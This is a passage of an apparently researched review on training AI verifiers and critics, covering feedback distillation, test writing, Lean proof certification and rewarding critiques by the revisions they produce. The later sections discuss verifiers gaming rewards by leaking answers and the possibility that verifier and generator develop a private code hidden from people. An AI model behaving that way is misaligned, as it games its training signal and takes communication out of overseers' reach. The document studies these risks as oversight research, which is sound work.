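The error message comes from outside the model, but the model has to interpret it. SDPO helped larger models most, brought little improvement at 0.6 billion parameters, and did worse than RLVR on Qwen2.5-1.5B. It also needed a teacher that changed slowly. When the teacher always used the student's latest weights, accuracy peaked at 36.1%, compared with about 50% for teachers that changed gradually, and training eventually broke down. An outside signal is therefore not enough to make training stable if the model has to interpret it.

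### Learning from written criticism

Feedback can also be a written explanation of what is wrong. *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback* (Song, Chen and colleagues, 2026) defines a setting in which a model receives written feedback during training but not afterwards. The feedback could come from a person or a program that runs code. In the paper's experiments it came from a judge, so the results show how to learn from criticism but not that the criticism was based on an outside check.

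Simply rewarding the model over several rounds taught it to use feedback but barely improved its first attempts. But when Wu and Raghunathan trained a generator inside the loop, its first attempts improved a lot. The two studies used different feedback and rewarded different things, and it isn't clear which difference matters.

Song and colleagues propose two ways to improve first attempts. In self-distillation, the model writes an attempt $y_0$, reads the feedback and writes a revision $y_1$. Training then makes good revisions more probable as answers to the original problem, with no feedback in view. For $N$ pairs of attempts and revisions, the advantage of revision $i$ is

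$$A_i = R(y_1^i) - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} R(y_0^j).$$

The formula subtracts the average score of the first attempts rather than the more usual average score of the revisions. Suppose feedback makes revisions correct 95% of the time. In a group of eight, all the revisions will then be correct about 66% of the time. Subtracting their own average would then give each one an advantage of zero, and the model would learn nothing from that group. If a quarter of the first attempts were correct, the formula instead gives each correct revision an advantage of 0.75.

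The other method, feedback modelling, trains the model to predict the criticism an attempt will receive. The model can then criticise and revise its own attempts without outside help. Both methods outperformed ordinary reinforcement learning on reasoning puzzles, competition mathematics and creative writing.

Feedback modelling effectively trains a verifier without anyone having to grade its criticism. But when the feedback comes from a judge, the model also learns the judge's mistakes. An interpreter would be a safer source, because whether a program divides by zero on a given input doesn't depend on anyone's opinion.

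### Teaching a verifier to write tests

A test is a kind of criticism that a computer can check. For example, the criticism "Your rule turns 12/24 into 1/4" includes an input, so a computer can run the rule on 12/24 and check whether the result is 1/4.

In *ReVeal*, Jin, Xu and colleagues (2026) train a model to write programs and tests together. In each turn, the model writes a program, constructs tests for it, runs them and uses the results to improve the program. Training assigns credit to individual turns, so it can reward good checking as well as good code. Although the model trained on only three turns, it kept improving its programs for more than 20 turns on LiveCodeBench. An earlier version of the paper (2025) reported 19 turns. Pass@k also rose, which suggests that the method did more than sharpen the model's existing abilities.

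When a model writes its own tests, the environment's feedback loses some of the independence that makes it useful. Suppose the model simplifies fractions by cancelling matching digits, and it writes a test that requires 12/24 to become 1/4 instead of 1/2. A program that uses the same method will pass. The computer runs the program to get its actual output, but the test compares that output with an answer the model supplied, so the same misunderstanding can produce both.

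One safeguard is to run each proposed test on a program known to be correct and reject the test if that program fails. This filters out wrong tests but not useless ones, so training could reward tests that a correct program passes and a faulty one fails. If the faulty program is the digit-cancelling one, a correct test on 12/24 would earn a reward, but the test on 16/64 would not, because the faulty program passes it.

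Test results can also supply the labels for training a verifier's verdicts, as answer keys do in mathematics. Labels from only the three tests above would reward a verifier for accepting the digit-cancelling program.

Error messages might also replace the reference solutions in self-trained verification. The teacher would see that the program returned 1/4 instead of 1/2 for 12/24, and the student would learn to find the fault from the program alone. This seems promising because a message that includes the failing input makes the error easier to find. SDPO provides some indirect support, though it trained a generator, not a verifier. A verifier trained this way could check programs that have no tests, or that would be slow or dangerous to run.

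### What a proof checker certifies

An accepted Lean proof leaves much less room for error than a set of tests because it covers every case of the statement, but it doesn't show that the statement is the right one. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* also distinguishes whether a proof is valid from whether it proves the right statement. It recommends the same stricter checking program, called comparator, for unreviewed AI-generated proofs and deliberately misleading ones.

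Fermat's Last Theorem is that no positive whole numbers $a$, $b$ and $c$ satisfy $a^n + b^n = c^n$ when $n$ is a whole number of at least 3. Xena shows a short Lean version that looks right but is false because it uses natural numbers instead of positive whole numbers. Lean's natural numbers include zero, so $0^3 + 0^3 = 0^3$ is a counterexample.

Someone would probably notice this mistake, because nobody could prove the false statement. A mistake that makes a statement too easy to prove is more dangerous. If the conditions accidentally required $n$ to be both at least 3 and at most 2, no number would meet them, and Lean would accept a trivial proof.

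Formal code can also prove less than the paper it accompanies. In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 AI-written mathematics papers, about 45% of them with Lean code. According to Xena, the code for around 38 of 290 theorems doesn't state the paper's main result. One of these papers proves Lech's conjecture, an algebra problem from 1960, but its Lean code covers only a corollary. Readers therefore can't assume that a paper's main result has been formally checked just because the paper comes with Lean code. OpenAI hadn't said that the code covered every main result, and the gaps don't mean the proofs are wrong. By mid-November, OpenAI had withdrawn three papers because of a sign error, and none of them had Lean code.

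Someone who knows Lean can often check a statement quickly, but this depends on how many new definitions it needs. The company Axiom used AI to formalise the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists the basic building blocks of all finite groups. The statement relies on about 5,600 lines of definitions. Xena argues that the best evidence for the statement's accuracy is that Axiom's system managed to prove it. The proof is reasonable evidence against accidental mistakes that make the statement false, but much weaker evidence against mistakes that make it too easy to prove.

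Lean may also check a different argument from the one in the paper. OpenAI produced a written proof and a Lean proof that solutions to the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, can "blow up", meaning that the fluid's speed becomes infinite. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) compared the two proofs in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* and found that they don't correspond. Scientific American had reported that certification in Lean "all but guarantees" the proof's correctness. Both claims can be true, because Lean can establish the theorem by one argument while the written argument contains a mistake.

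Bastounis and colleagues also prove that resolving the ambiguities in mathematical prose is, in general, harder than any computational problem, including deciding whether an arbitrary program will ever stop. The result covers mathematical texts as a whole, so it doesn't rule out translating a particular proof faithfully.

The mismatch between written and formal proofs is a serious problem for training a verifier. Suppose a training program translates written proofs into Lean and labels each one "correct" if its translation compiles. If the translating model repairs a gap, the flawed original is still labeled "correct", and the verifier learns to accept the gap. Compiling in Lean is reliable evidence that the formal proof is correct, but labeling the written proof "correct" also requires evidence that the two match.

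*AutoformBench* (Cabannes, 2026) avoids the problem of wrong statements by having mathematicians with Lean experience write and audit the formal statements for its 341 tasks, which come from 24 advanced sources. AI agents had to supply the proofs. Success depended less on the area of mathematics than on whether an agent could build the missing definitions and intermediate results. This division of labour seems good for oversight, as long as the statements are much shorter than the proofs.

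### The polynomial Hirsch conjecture

A result from November 2026 shows how much human checking Lean can replace. A polytope is a flat-sided shape in any number of dimensions, and its diameter is the largest number of edges needed to get from one corner to another. A cube has three dimensions, six faces and a diameter of three. The polynomial Hirsch conjecture is that a single polynomial in the number of faces and dimensions limits the diameter of every polytope.

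In 2010, the mathematician Gil Kalai ran an open online collaboration that tried to prove or disprove the polynomial Hirsch conjecture. On November 24, 2026, OpenAI released an AI-generated disproof. The counterexamples have only twice as many faces as dimensions, and their diameters grow faster than any polynomial (Kalai, 2026, *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False and Other Big News*).

Sophie Huiberts, an optimisation researcher, accepted the result without reading the proof. In *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!*, she wrote, "I see they have a Lean certificate so I believe the claim." An expert could therefore rely on a difficult new proof without checking its steps, which is the kind of saving of effort that scalable oversight aims for.

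Someone still has to read the definitions. If a formal definition of "polytope" accidentally allowed two separate blocks to count as one shape, the conjecture would fail trivially, because no path of edges would connect the blocks. Checking for such mistakes takes far less work than checking the proof, but most readers will leave it to others. In Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026), the mathematician Benjamin Friedman says he believes results checked in Lean, but calls this "basically an appeal to authority".

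People also had to work out what the theorem means in practice. It matters for the simplex method, a standard way of solving optimisation problems, which in theory moves along a polytope's edges from corner to corner. The disproof means that no version of this method can visit only exact corners and always finish in polynomial time. But Huiberts expects little practical effect. The smallest polytope in the construction reportedly has $10^{10^{19}}$ dimensions, and real simplex programs slightly alter the problem's limits or costs as they work. Huiberts and colleagues had already proved that versions that alter the limits run in polynomial time.

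## Can a verifier be trained on whether its feedback helps?

A computer can't test a comment such as "You gave every term the same weight" the way it can test a program or a proof, but it can test the solution that the generator writes after reading the comment. Wu and Raghunathan's remaining suggestion is to train the verifier on the result of that test. Researchers had already tried versions of this in 2025, usually calling the verifier a critic.

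### Scoring a criticism by its revisions

1. The generator writes a solution $y_0$.
2. The verifier writes $N$ criticisms of it, $f_1, \dots, f_N$.
3. The generator revises the solution $M$ times under each criticism. Call the $j$-th revision under criticism $i$ $y_{ij}$.
4. A check $R$ scores the original and every revision.
5. Training makes the criticisms that led to the largest improvements more probable.

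The value of a criticism is the average score of its revisions minus the score of the original:

$$U(f_i) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M} R(y_{ij}) - R(y_0).$$

In the earlier sequence problem, the generator answered 1010 instead of 1347. Suppose the verifier writes two criticisms and the generator revises its answer four times in response to each.

| Criticism | Correct revisions | Value | Advantage |
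|---|---|---|---|
| "The answer looks wrong. Check your arithmetic." | 1 of 4 | 0.25 | −1 |
| "You gave all the starting terms equal weight, but the later ones enter more of the averages." | 3 of 4 | 0.75 | +1 |

Training would favour the second criticism, although nobody has read either one. Subtracting $R(y_0)$ doesn't change the advantages here, because both criticisms are about the same solution.

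The ranking is noisy, though. If two criticisms led to correct revisions 40% and 60% of the time, sampling four revisions for each would rank them in the wrong order 17% of the time and tie them 23% of the time. With only two criticisms, the advantages are always −1 and +1 unless there is a tie, so a difference caused by one lucky revision can count as much as a real one.

In *Teaching Language Models to Critique via Reinforcement Learning*, Xie, Chen and colleagues (2025) used this kind of reward for programming. They checked solutions with unit tests and trained only the verifier, not the generator. On CodeContests, a set of competition problems, the generator solved 7.88% of the problems at first and 8.36% after reading an untrained verifier's criticism. With the trained verifier's criticism it solved 11.76%, the same as with criticism from an untrained verifier that could see the test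 results. Xie and colleagues had first trained the verifier to imitate criticisms written with access to test results, but after that stage alone the generator still solved only 8.36%, so the reward for successful revisions seems to have produced the gain.

### Comparing each revision with the original

Many tasks have no tests or answer key. For these, *Training Language Model to Critique for Better Refinement* (Yu, Xiang and colleagues, 2025) proposes a method called RCO, which uses another model as a judge. The verifier writes four criticisms of the original answer, and the generator writes five revisions based on each. The judge, Qwen-2.5-72B-Instruct, compares every revision with the original twice, swapping their order the second time. Each comparison scores 1 if the judge picks the revision, 0.5 for a tie and 0 if it picks the original. A criticism's value is the average of its ten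 scores.

Yu and colleagues compared this with a simpler method that trains the verifier on a model's preferences between the criticisms themselves. The table gives results, in percent, for a verifier based on Llama-3-8B-Instruct.

| Verifier | Preference for the revision, judged by GPT-4 | Harder maths (MATH) | Grade-school maths | Basic programming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original answers) | – | 17.1 | 42.1 | 35.8 |
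| Untrained | 75.8 | 25.4 | 58.1 | 39.3 |
| Trained on preferences between criticisms | 72.9 | 21.9 | 60.8 | 39.0 |
| Trained on preferences between revision and original | 84.3 | 32.3 | 71.0 | 41.1 |

The last three columns are the strongest evidence because they rely on known answers and program tests instead of a model's judgment. They show that a verifier trained on a model's preferences can give feedback that makes answers more accurate. Training on preferences between criticisms had little effect by comparison.

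Human evaluators also preferred RCO's criticisms to those of the verifier trained on criticism preferences, by 38.0% to 29.5%, with ties making up the rest. They preferred the revisions that followed RCO's criticisms by a wider margin, 47.5% to 27.0%. How good a criticism looks is therefore a rather poor guide to how much it helps.

Yu and colleagues tried several other judges, including the verifier's own base model, and all but the least accurate one gave similar results. But GPT-4 preferred the revision 72.6% of the time even when the generator revised with no criticism at all, so a high preference score alone is weak evidence that the criticism helped.

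### How much the refinement reward adds

In *RefCritic*, Tang, Xiang and colleagues (2025) found that a verifier can learn to give good verdicts without learning to give useful feedback. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B on criticisms from a stronger model. On the 2025 AIME problems, the accuracy of its verdicts rose from 51.8% to 80.6%, but accuracy after revision rose only from 14.5% to 15.0%.

They then added reinforcement learning with two rewards. The verdict reward is like the one in self-trained verification. The refinement reward is the share of eight revisions that reach the known answer, and the verifier can earn it only by rejecting a wrong solution. For example, if two of the eight revisions are correct, the verifier earns 1 for rejecting the wrong solution and 0.25 for the revisions. If it accepts the wrong solution, it earns nothing.

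Because revisions take a lot of compute, Tang and colleagues used only the verdict reward for the first 600 steps and both rewards for the next 300. The table shows percent accuracy after one round of criticism and revision.

| Training of the verifier | AIME 2025 | AIME 2024 | Olympiad problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| No verifier | 14.4 | 13.7 | 45.8 |
| Imitation only | 15.0 | 15.2 | 46.6 |
| Then verdict reward for 600 steps | 18.5 | 19.1 | 51.4 |
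| Then verdict reward for 300 more steps | 19.6 | 21.7 | 53.6 |
| Or both rewards for 300 more steps | 21.2 | 23.0 | 55.7 |

The last two rows have the same number of training steps, so comparing them isolates the effect of the refinement reward, which added 1.3 to 2.1 points. On AIME 2025, 5.2 of the 6.8 points gained came without any refinement reward. For a second model, distilled from DeepSeek-R1, the final stage raised accuracy on AIME 2025 from 55.1% to 56.3% but slightly lowered it on the other two tests.

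Verdict training helped much more here than in Wu and Raghunathan's experiments, where it helped only marginally. This may be because Tang and colleagues kept at most one correct and one incorrect solution to each problem in the training data, so a verifier couldn't do well by rejecting nearly everything.

Rewarding only the revisions causes a different problem. Xi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Critique-RL*, tried this on grade-school mathematics. When they rewarded the revision for being correct, or for improving on the original, the verifier became too conservative, protecting correct answers but doing little to fix wrong ones. When they gave a reward of 1 for fixing a wrong answer and 0.2 for preserving a right one, it became too aggressive and also spoiled correct answers. In each case, the verifier got better at judging either correct or incorrect solutions and worse at judging the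 other kind. They therefore trained the verifier's verdicts first, then rewarded both verdicts and revisions while penalising large departures from the first-stage model.

*ReCrit* (2026) addresses the same problem by assigning separate rewards to repairing an answer, preserving it, damaging it and failing to fix it. Rewarding only the final answer worked poorly. A mild penalty for leaving an answer wrong improved correction, but a strong one encouraged the model to change answers without enough evidence.

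### Rewarding the whole chain

A revision may improve for reasons unrelated to the criticism. Kim, Khalifa and colleagues (2026), in *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation*, compared three ways of dealing with this in creative writing and research reports, which have no answer key. All three used gpt-oss-120B, a large open model, as the judge:

- For criticism quality, the judge rates the criticism without considering the revision.
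- For outcome gain, the judge compares the revision with the original.
- For the whole chain, the judge reads the request, the original, the criticism and the revision. It scores whether the criticism identified a real weakness, whether the generator acted on it, and whether that aspect improved.

The next table shows how much one revision by Qwen3-8B raised scores on WritingBench. The original responses averaged 72.33, and only the feedback varied.

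| Feedback given to the generator | Change in score |
|---|---|
| None | +0.97 |
| Generic criticism | +1.01 |
| Criticism of a different response | +0.55 |
| From gpt-oss-120B, with no special training | +1.49 |
| From an 8B verifier trained on criticism quality | +1.90 |
| From an 8B verifier trained on outcome gain | +2.11 |
| From an 8B verifier trained on the whole chain | +2.78 |

The generator would have achieved nearly half of the gain seen with the outcome-trained verifier even without criticism. But the whole-chain verifier's advantage disappeared when its feedback was replaced with feedback on a different response, which is good evidence that the content of the feedback mattered.

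Kim and colleagues argue that outcome gain does worse because it doesn't separate improvement caused by the criticism from improvement that would have happened anyway. This is only part of the explanation. All the criticisms in a group concern the same response, so any improvement the generator would have made anyway is, on average, the same for each and cancels out of the advantages, but random variation between revisions remains. The experiment used one revision per criticism, so this variation could be large, and averaging several revisions might close some of the gap.

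The whole-chain reward's lead over outcome gain also depends on model judges. Claude Opus 4.8 and gpt-oss-120B chose the same best candidate out of four for 89.5% of the prompts, but they may have similar preferences. In a human test on 50 prompts, a generator trained with the whole-chain verifier beat one trained with gpt-oss-120B's feedback by 35 to 7. That test didn't include the outcome-trained verifier.

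Wu and Raghunathan kept the verifier fixed while training the generator, whereas Kim and colleagues also trained the two alternately over three rounds. In each round, they trained the verifier on the current generator's responses, then trained the generator to favour its better revisions over the originals. The generator scored 76.72 on WritingBench, compared with 75.96 when each model was trained in a single stage on the same total number of examples. People preferred the generator trained in rounds by 36 to 5. These results support updating the verifier as the generator's weaknesses change.

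### Separating the verifier's gains from the generator's

When both models improve, the final score doesn't show which one caused the gain. Meng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Learning the Loop, Not Just the Page* by mixing model versions from different stages of training. In their system, one model writes an interactive web page, criticises its code and revises it. A program operates the page in a browser to check whether it works, but the model doesn't see those results when it writes its criticism.

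They saved the model after 20, 30 and 45 training steps and paired the generator from one stage with the verifier from another. Let $S(g, v)$ be the score with the generator from step $g$ and the verifier from step $v$. The total gain then splits into two parts:

$$S(45,45) - S(20,20) = \big[S(20,45) - S(20,20)\big] + \big[S(45,45) - S(20,45)\big].$$

The first bracket changes only the verifier, and the second changes only the generator. The total rose from 38.4 to 41.5 on WebRise, a benchmark of working web pages. Later verifiers improved results with every generator, and later generators improved them with every verifier, so both contributed to the gain.

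This test has two limits. The reviser always came from the same step as the generator, so the generator's share includes any improvement in using feedback. The three roles also share all their weights, so a later verifier has also had more training in writing and repairing pages. That training could have improved its criticism even if the reward for helpful feedback had little effect.

Comparing verifier rewards gives more direct evidence. In this comparison, the verdict reward depends on whether the verifier correctly identifies which requirements the page meets.

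| Reward for the verifier | WebRise | WebGen-Bench (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None (revision without criticism) | 40.0 | 26.7 |
| Verdicts only | 40.5 | 33.2 |
| Improvement only | 38.0 | 34.6 |
| Both from the start | 39.5 | 33.2 |
| Verdicts first, then both | 41.5 | 38.9 |

A verifier rewarded only for improvement did worse than no criticism on WebRise, but it did much better on another benchmark, WebGen-Bench. Training the verifier on verdicts first gave the best result on both, which agrees with the mathematics studies. The size of the benefit is much less certain, since criticism added 1.5 points on one benchmark and 12.2 on the other.

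### When the feedback gives away the answer

A verifier could earn a high refinement reward by writing only "The answer is 1347." Without a reference solution, it would have to solve the problem itself to do this. The final answer may then be right, but the verifier has acted as a second solver, and its feedback doesn't explain what was wrong. A verifier that can see the reference could copy the answer from it, so this reward would be especially risky for the teacher in self-trained verification.

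On a yes-or-no question, the verifier's verdict alone reveals the answer. *ProCrit* (2026), which trains a verifier to help detect sarcasm, rewards feedback only when a fixed generator makes a verifiable correction after reading it. If the only possible answers are "sarcastic" and "not sarcastic", the generator can make that correction by switching its answer whenever the verifier rejects it.

Researchers have tried several ways to stop feedback from revealing the solution. Tang and colleagues removed examples that risked doing so from their fine-tuning data, but the later refinement reward could still encourage leaks. *In-Place Feedback* (2025) and *Feedback Friction* (2025) hide the answer in the feedback before the generator reads it. *Beyond Repeated Sampling* (2026) has a separate model check whether a hint states the answer or an equivalent expression. That model's instructions allow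 partial set-ups, so a hint could still give away most of the solution.

*One Refiner to Unlock Them All* (2026) builds a penalty into the reward. It trains a model to rewrite questions, but the same reward could apply to feedback:

$$R = R_{\text{acc}} - \lambda R_{\text{leak}}.$$

$R_{\text{acc}}$ is 1 if the solver then gets the right answer. $R_{\text{leak}}$ is 1 if the rewritten question reduces a judge model's perplexity on the right answer by more than a threshold factor. Lower perplexity means the model assigns the answer a higher probability. If perplexity falls from 10 to 2, for example, the ratio is 5, and the penalty applies if the threshold is below 5. But good feedback should also lower perplexity on the right answer, so a low threshold would penalize useful explanations.

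A better test might be to change the problem after the verifier has written its feedback. For example, if the sequence problem had 1,000 starting terms instead of 2,020, the answer would be 667. The feedback "The answer is 1347" would then be useless, but the explanation about unequal weights would still help. This test requires variants with known answers, and none of these studies tried it.

Feedback that leaks the answer can also distort research on what makes feedback useful. *Investigating Learner-Aware Design of LLM-Generated Educational Feedback* (2026) compared how different kinds of feedback affected learners' revisions. After the study excluded such leaks, two of the five significant differences were no longer significant.

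### Could the two models develop a private code?

A verifier might also learn to use an odd phrase that makes one particular generator change its method. The phrase would earn a reward even if it meant nothing to a person or another model. None of these studies looked for such codes directly, but tests with other generators provide some evidence about them, because such a code shouldn't work on an unfamiliar generator.

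The verifier trained by Xie and colleagues also raised GPT-4o's success rate on CodeContests by up to 23.5% in relative terms. GPT-4o took no part in the training, so the feedback must be useful beyond the training setup.

Kim and colleagues trained three verifiers, each for a different generator, and then used each verifier to train Qwen3-8B. The verifier trained for Qwen3-8B raised its score by 3.63 points, compared with 2.75 for the Qwen3-4B verifier and 2.29 for the Llama-3.2-3B verifier. The other two verifiers therefore produced most of the same gain, although some of it might have appeared without any verifier training. The difference between the verifiers could reflect sensible tailoring, such as simpler instructions for a weaker model, or signals that only one generator can interpret.

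A private code is probably most likely when one model plays both roles and training updates them together, as in the web-page system. Researchers could check for one by having an unrelated model paraphrase the feedback before the generator reads it. If the paraphrase kept the meaning but the benefit disappeared, the generator would have been responding to the wording.

### Improvement still has to be measured

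This kind of training removes the need for people to grade criticisms, but something still has to grade the revisions. The table shows what each method used to grade revisions and how many revisions it needed for one solution.

| Study | Criticisms | Revisions of each | Total revisions | What judged them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yu and colleagues | 4 | 5 | 20 | A 72B model |
| Tang and colleagues | 8 | 8 | 64 | Known answers |
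| Kim and colleagues | 4 | 1 | 4 | A 120B model |
| Meng and colleagues | 3 | 3 | 9 | Browser tests |

Known answers are the clearest standard, but rewards based on them can't credit feedback that corrects only the reasoning, as in the 16/64 example. A judge that reads the whole chain could reward such feedback, but only if the judge can recognise the faulty step. Browser tests depend less on a model's opinion. In a sample of 300 interactions, their results matched two human reviewers' judgments 88% and 90% of the time, while the reviewers agreed with each other 92% of the time.

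Using one model as both teacher and judge makes the results harder to trust. In *CriticGen*, Du, Zuo and colleagues (2026) trained a model to imitate GPT-5's criticisms and revisions instead of rewarding it for improving answers. GPT-5 then rated 73.17% of the answers as improved. Some of that figure may reflect GPT-5's bias toward revisions like its own.

The scale of the score matters too. *No More Stale Feedback* (2026) argues that a small improvement to a nearly perfect solution is harder to achieve, and should earn more, than an equal improvement to a poor one. If $s_0$ is the original score and $s_1$ the revised one, its reward works out as

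$$\ln\frac{1 - s_0 + \eta}{1 - s_1 + \eta},$$

where $\eta$ is a small constant that keeps the reward finite. If $\eta$ is negligible, a rise from 0.10 to 0.15 earns about 0.06, while a rise from 0.90 to 0.95 earns about 0.69. This encourages the verifier to look for subtle flaws, but it also magnifies the judge's errors. A mistake of 0.05 near the top of the scale would count about twelve times as much as the same mistake near the bottom.

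The extra revisions can take a lot of compute. Tang and colleagues used 128 solutions per training step, so eight criticisms per solution and eight revisions per criticism would mean up to 8,192 revisions per step, or about 2.5 million over 300 steps. Fewer may be enough. When Yu and colleagues cut their method from twenty revisions per solution to two, the results were slightly worse but still beat training on preferences between criticisms.

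Self-trained verification avoids this extra compute because the teacher only rereads the student's feedback, but it never checks during verifier training whether that feedback helps. A verifier could be trained with both methods, using the reference solution to guide the wording of its feedback and a few revisions to test whether the feedback helps. Wu and Raghunathan didn't compare their method with a refinement reward, so it isn't clear whether the combination would be worth the extra compute.

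## Does verification keep up with stronger generators and less checkable tasks?

A verifier learns from the mistakes of particular generators, which in most studies so far were small models solving mathematics problems. To be useful for oversight, it also has to catch the mistakes of stronger generators, including on tasks where it is less clear what counts as a mistake.

### Stronger generators make subtler mistakes

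Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Variation in Verification*, had 15 general-purpose models check one another's solutions to problems in mathematics, general knowledge and verbal reasoning. The share of wrong solutions a verifier caught depended heavily on which model had written them. Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong mathematics solutions by Llama-3.1-8B, but only 17% of those by the much stronger Qwen3-32B. The comparison used only problems that every generator got wrong at least once, so differences in problem difficulty alone don't explain the gap.

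Weaker models often contradict themselves, which is easy to notice. A stronger model may overlook a case early and then reason consistently from there, as the generator did in the watch problem.

When a verifier accepts more wrong solutions from a stronger generator, it can cancel much of the benefit of using that generator. Suppose a verifier accepts 90% of correct solutions from both generators, and accepts wrong ones at the rates above (32% for the weaker generator and 83% for the stronger). If the weaker generator is right 30% of the time, 55% of its accepted solutions are correct. If the stronger one is right 50% of the time, only 52% of its accepted solutions are correct. Zhou and colleagues measured a smaller effect. On 181 fairly easy mathematics problems, checking with GPT-4o shrank the accuracy gap between Gemma2-9B and Gemma2-27B from 10.3 points to 2.5. Across the full sets of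 problems, checking reduced most gaps between weak and strong generators by 30–50%.

Verifiers accepted fewer correct solutions on harder problems, but difficulty didn't consistently change how many wrong ones they caught. This is probably because verifiers tend to solve the problem themselves and compare answers. In 39.1% of the cases where a verifier rejected a correct solution to a hard problem, it had made a mistake in its own solution.

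Better verifiers helped most on problems of medium difficulty. On hard mathematics problems, the average of the success rates for accepting correct solutions and rejecting wrong ones levelled off at around 65%, where guessing would score 50%. With strong generators, using GPT-4o as the verifier improved results little more than using Qwen2.5-7B.

Today's models are far better at both generating and verifying, so these rates are out of date. The relationship between generator and verifier is more likely to last, and it suggests that a verifier trained only once will fall behind an improving generator. Kim and colleagues similarly found that training the two models in alternation worked better than training each once.

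### Frontier models checking olympiad proofs

The result was similar on much harder problems. In *Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025), GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 wrote 200 solutions to 80 recent olympiad-level problems. Mathematical experts then spent over 500 hours marking all 1,860 steps. They marked a step wrong if it relied on an earlier mistake or used a result without enough justification.

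The benchmark scores a verifier by the harmonic mean of two rates, the share $a$ of correct steps it accepts and the share $d$ of wrong steps it rejects:

$$F = \frac{2ad}{a+d}.$$

A verifier that tosses a coin for every step scores 50%, and one that accepts everything scores zero.

| Verifier | Score on individual steps (%) |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 85.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.1 |
| gpt-oss-120B | 74.6 |
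| Claude Sonnet 4 | 60.4 |
| Qwen3-8B | 53.5 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.4 |

Weak verifiers failed by accepting almost everything. Llama's results imply that it accepted about 98% of the correct steps but rejected only 10% of the wrong ones. Qwen3-8B, a much smaller model trained for reasoning, did far better, so that training mattered more than size. When the three frontier models acted as verifiers, they all caught mistakes most easily in the work of Claude Sonnet 4, the weakest generator.

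Pandit and colleagues also found that models judged their own steps correctly more often than they wrote correct steps. They take this as a sign that a verifier may not need to be as strong as the generator. This is weak evidence, because a verifier that accepted every step would be right exactly as often as the generator, and the result shows only that the models did better than that.

The study also compared longer reasoning with repeated checks as ways to spend more compute on verification. Moving from low to high reasoning effort raised gpt-oss-20B's score from 59.7% to 70.9% and gpt-oss-120B's from 61.5% to 74.6%. But a majority vote over as many as 16 low-effort checks by gpt-oss-20B was barely better than a single check.

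Pandit and colleagues suggest that checking a proof is a sequential task, so several rushed readings can't replace a careful one. The voting rule may be another reason. If each reading independently finds a flaw 30% of the time, a majority of 15 readings report it only 5% of the time, but at least one reading finds it 99.5% of the time. The experiment shows that a majority vote is a poor way to combine repeated checks, but DeepSeek's repeated checks may still be useful because its pipeline can mark a proof down on the basis of a few confirmed objections.

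### Models that resemble each other

A verifier may also miss a mistake because it reasons the same way as the generator. In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) studied 37 models on nine kinds of task. Each verifier checked solutions from itself, its own model family, and other families. They measured the gain from checking as the share of accepted solutions that were correct minus the share of all solutions that were correct.

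Gains were largest when a model checked solutions from a different model family and smallest when it checked its own. Strong reasoning models such as Qwen3 gained almost nothing from self-checking. Models that were better at solving problems accepted more wrong solutions from themselves and their own family, but slightly fewer from other families. Across 108 pairs of models from different families, verifiers accepted more wrong answers and brought smaller gains when the two models' solutions were more alike.

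There are at least three possible reasons for the cross-family advantage:

- Models with similar training may share misconceptions, which would explain the results on similarity.
- Reasoning models have usually checked their work already. Qwen3 models did so in 96% of their solutions and DeepSeek models in 73%, compared with 1–2% for Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. The mistakes that remain are ones the model has already missed.
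- When a strong model checks other families, many of the solutions come from weaker models, whose mistakes are easier to catch.

The measure of gain can also overstate how much resampling helps. Suppose a generator always solves one problem and never solves another, and a verifier accepts every correct solution and half of the wrong ones. Two-thirds of the accepted solutions are correct, up from half of all solutions, but drawing new solutions until the verifier accepts one wouldn't improve accuracy on either problem. When Lu and colleagues resampled solutions up to ten times per problem, generator-verifier pairs with larger predicted gains tended to improve more. The comparisons between pairs are therefore more trustworthy than the sizes of the gains.

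In self-trained verification, Qwen3-8B checked solutions written by a copy of itself, which should be an unfavourable pairing. Training still made it a much better verifier, so at least some of the weakness can be corrected. Wu and Raghunathan didn't test whether the same training would work better with a verifier from another family.

### When a verifier should overrule a vote

A majority vote is a cheap alternative to verification, so a verifier has to give better evidence than the vote does. Agrawal, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Verification Beats Voting, If the Verifier Is Stronger*, turned this into a rule. Let $p(v)$ be the probability that an answer with $v$ votes is correct, and $o(v) = p(v)/(1-p(v))$ its odds. If a verifier accepts correct solutions at rate $a$ and wrong ones at rate $b$, its approval of an answer with $v_c$ votes justifies overruling a majority of $v_m$ votes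 only when

$$\frac{a}{b} > \frac{o(v_m)}{o(v_c)}.$$

On a sample of grade-school problems with four solutions each, answers with three votes were right 77.8% of the time and answers with one vote 9.7%. The odds of being right are about 3.5 and 0.11, respectively, so a verifier needs a ratio of about 32 to overrule a vote of three to one. Small models checking their own solutions had a ratio of only 1.6, while the much stronger gpt-oss-120b had a ratio of 47.5.

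The next table shows the percentage accuracy of each way of choosing among the same four solutions. The generators had 4–12 billion parameters. The structured check required the verifier to quote the facts each solution relied on and test its assumptions, while the free-form check let the verifier reason without a prescribed method.

| How the answer was chosen | Grade-school maths | MATH-500 | JEEBench (Indian entrance exam) |
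|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 88.5 | 56.4 | 24.0 |
| Structured check by the generator itself | 85.1 | 54.1 | 21.8 |
| Structured check by gpt-oss-120b | 93.5 | 62.3 | 27.5 |
| Free-form check by gpt-oss-120b | 94.1 | 66.0 | 36.7 |
| Perfect choice | 94.5 | 68.8 | 41.8 |

With the same instructions, the stronger verifier did better than the vote and self-checking did worse. The generators often looked at the right evidence but misread it. In one problem about payment for mowing a lawn, the model quoted the condition that the rate applied only after the first four mowings, then approved a solution that applied it to all of them.

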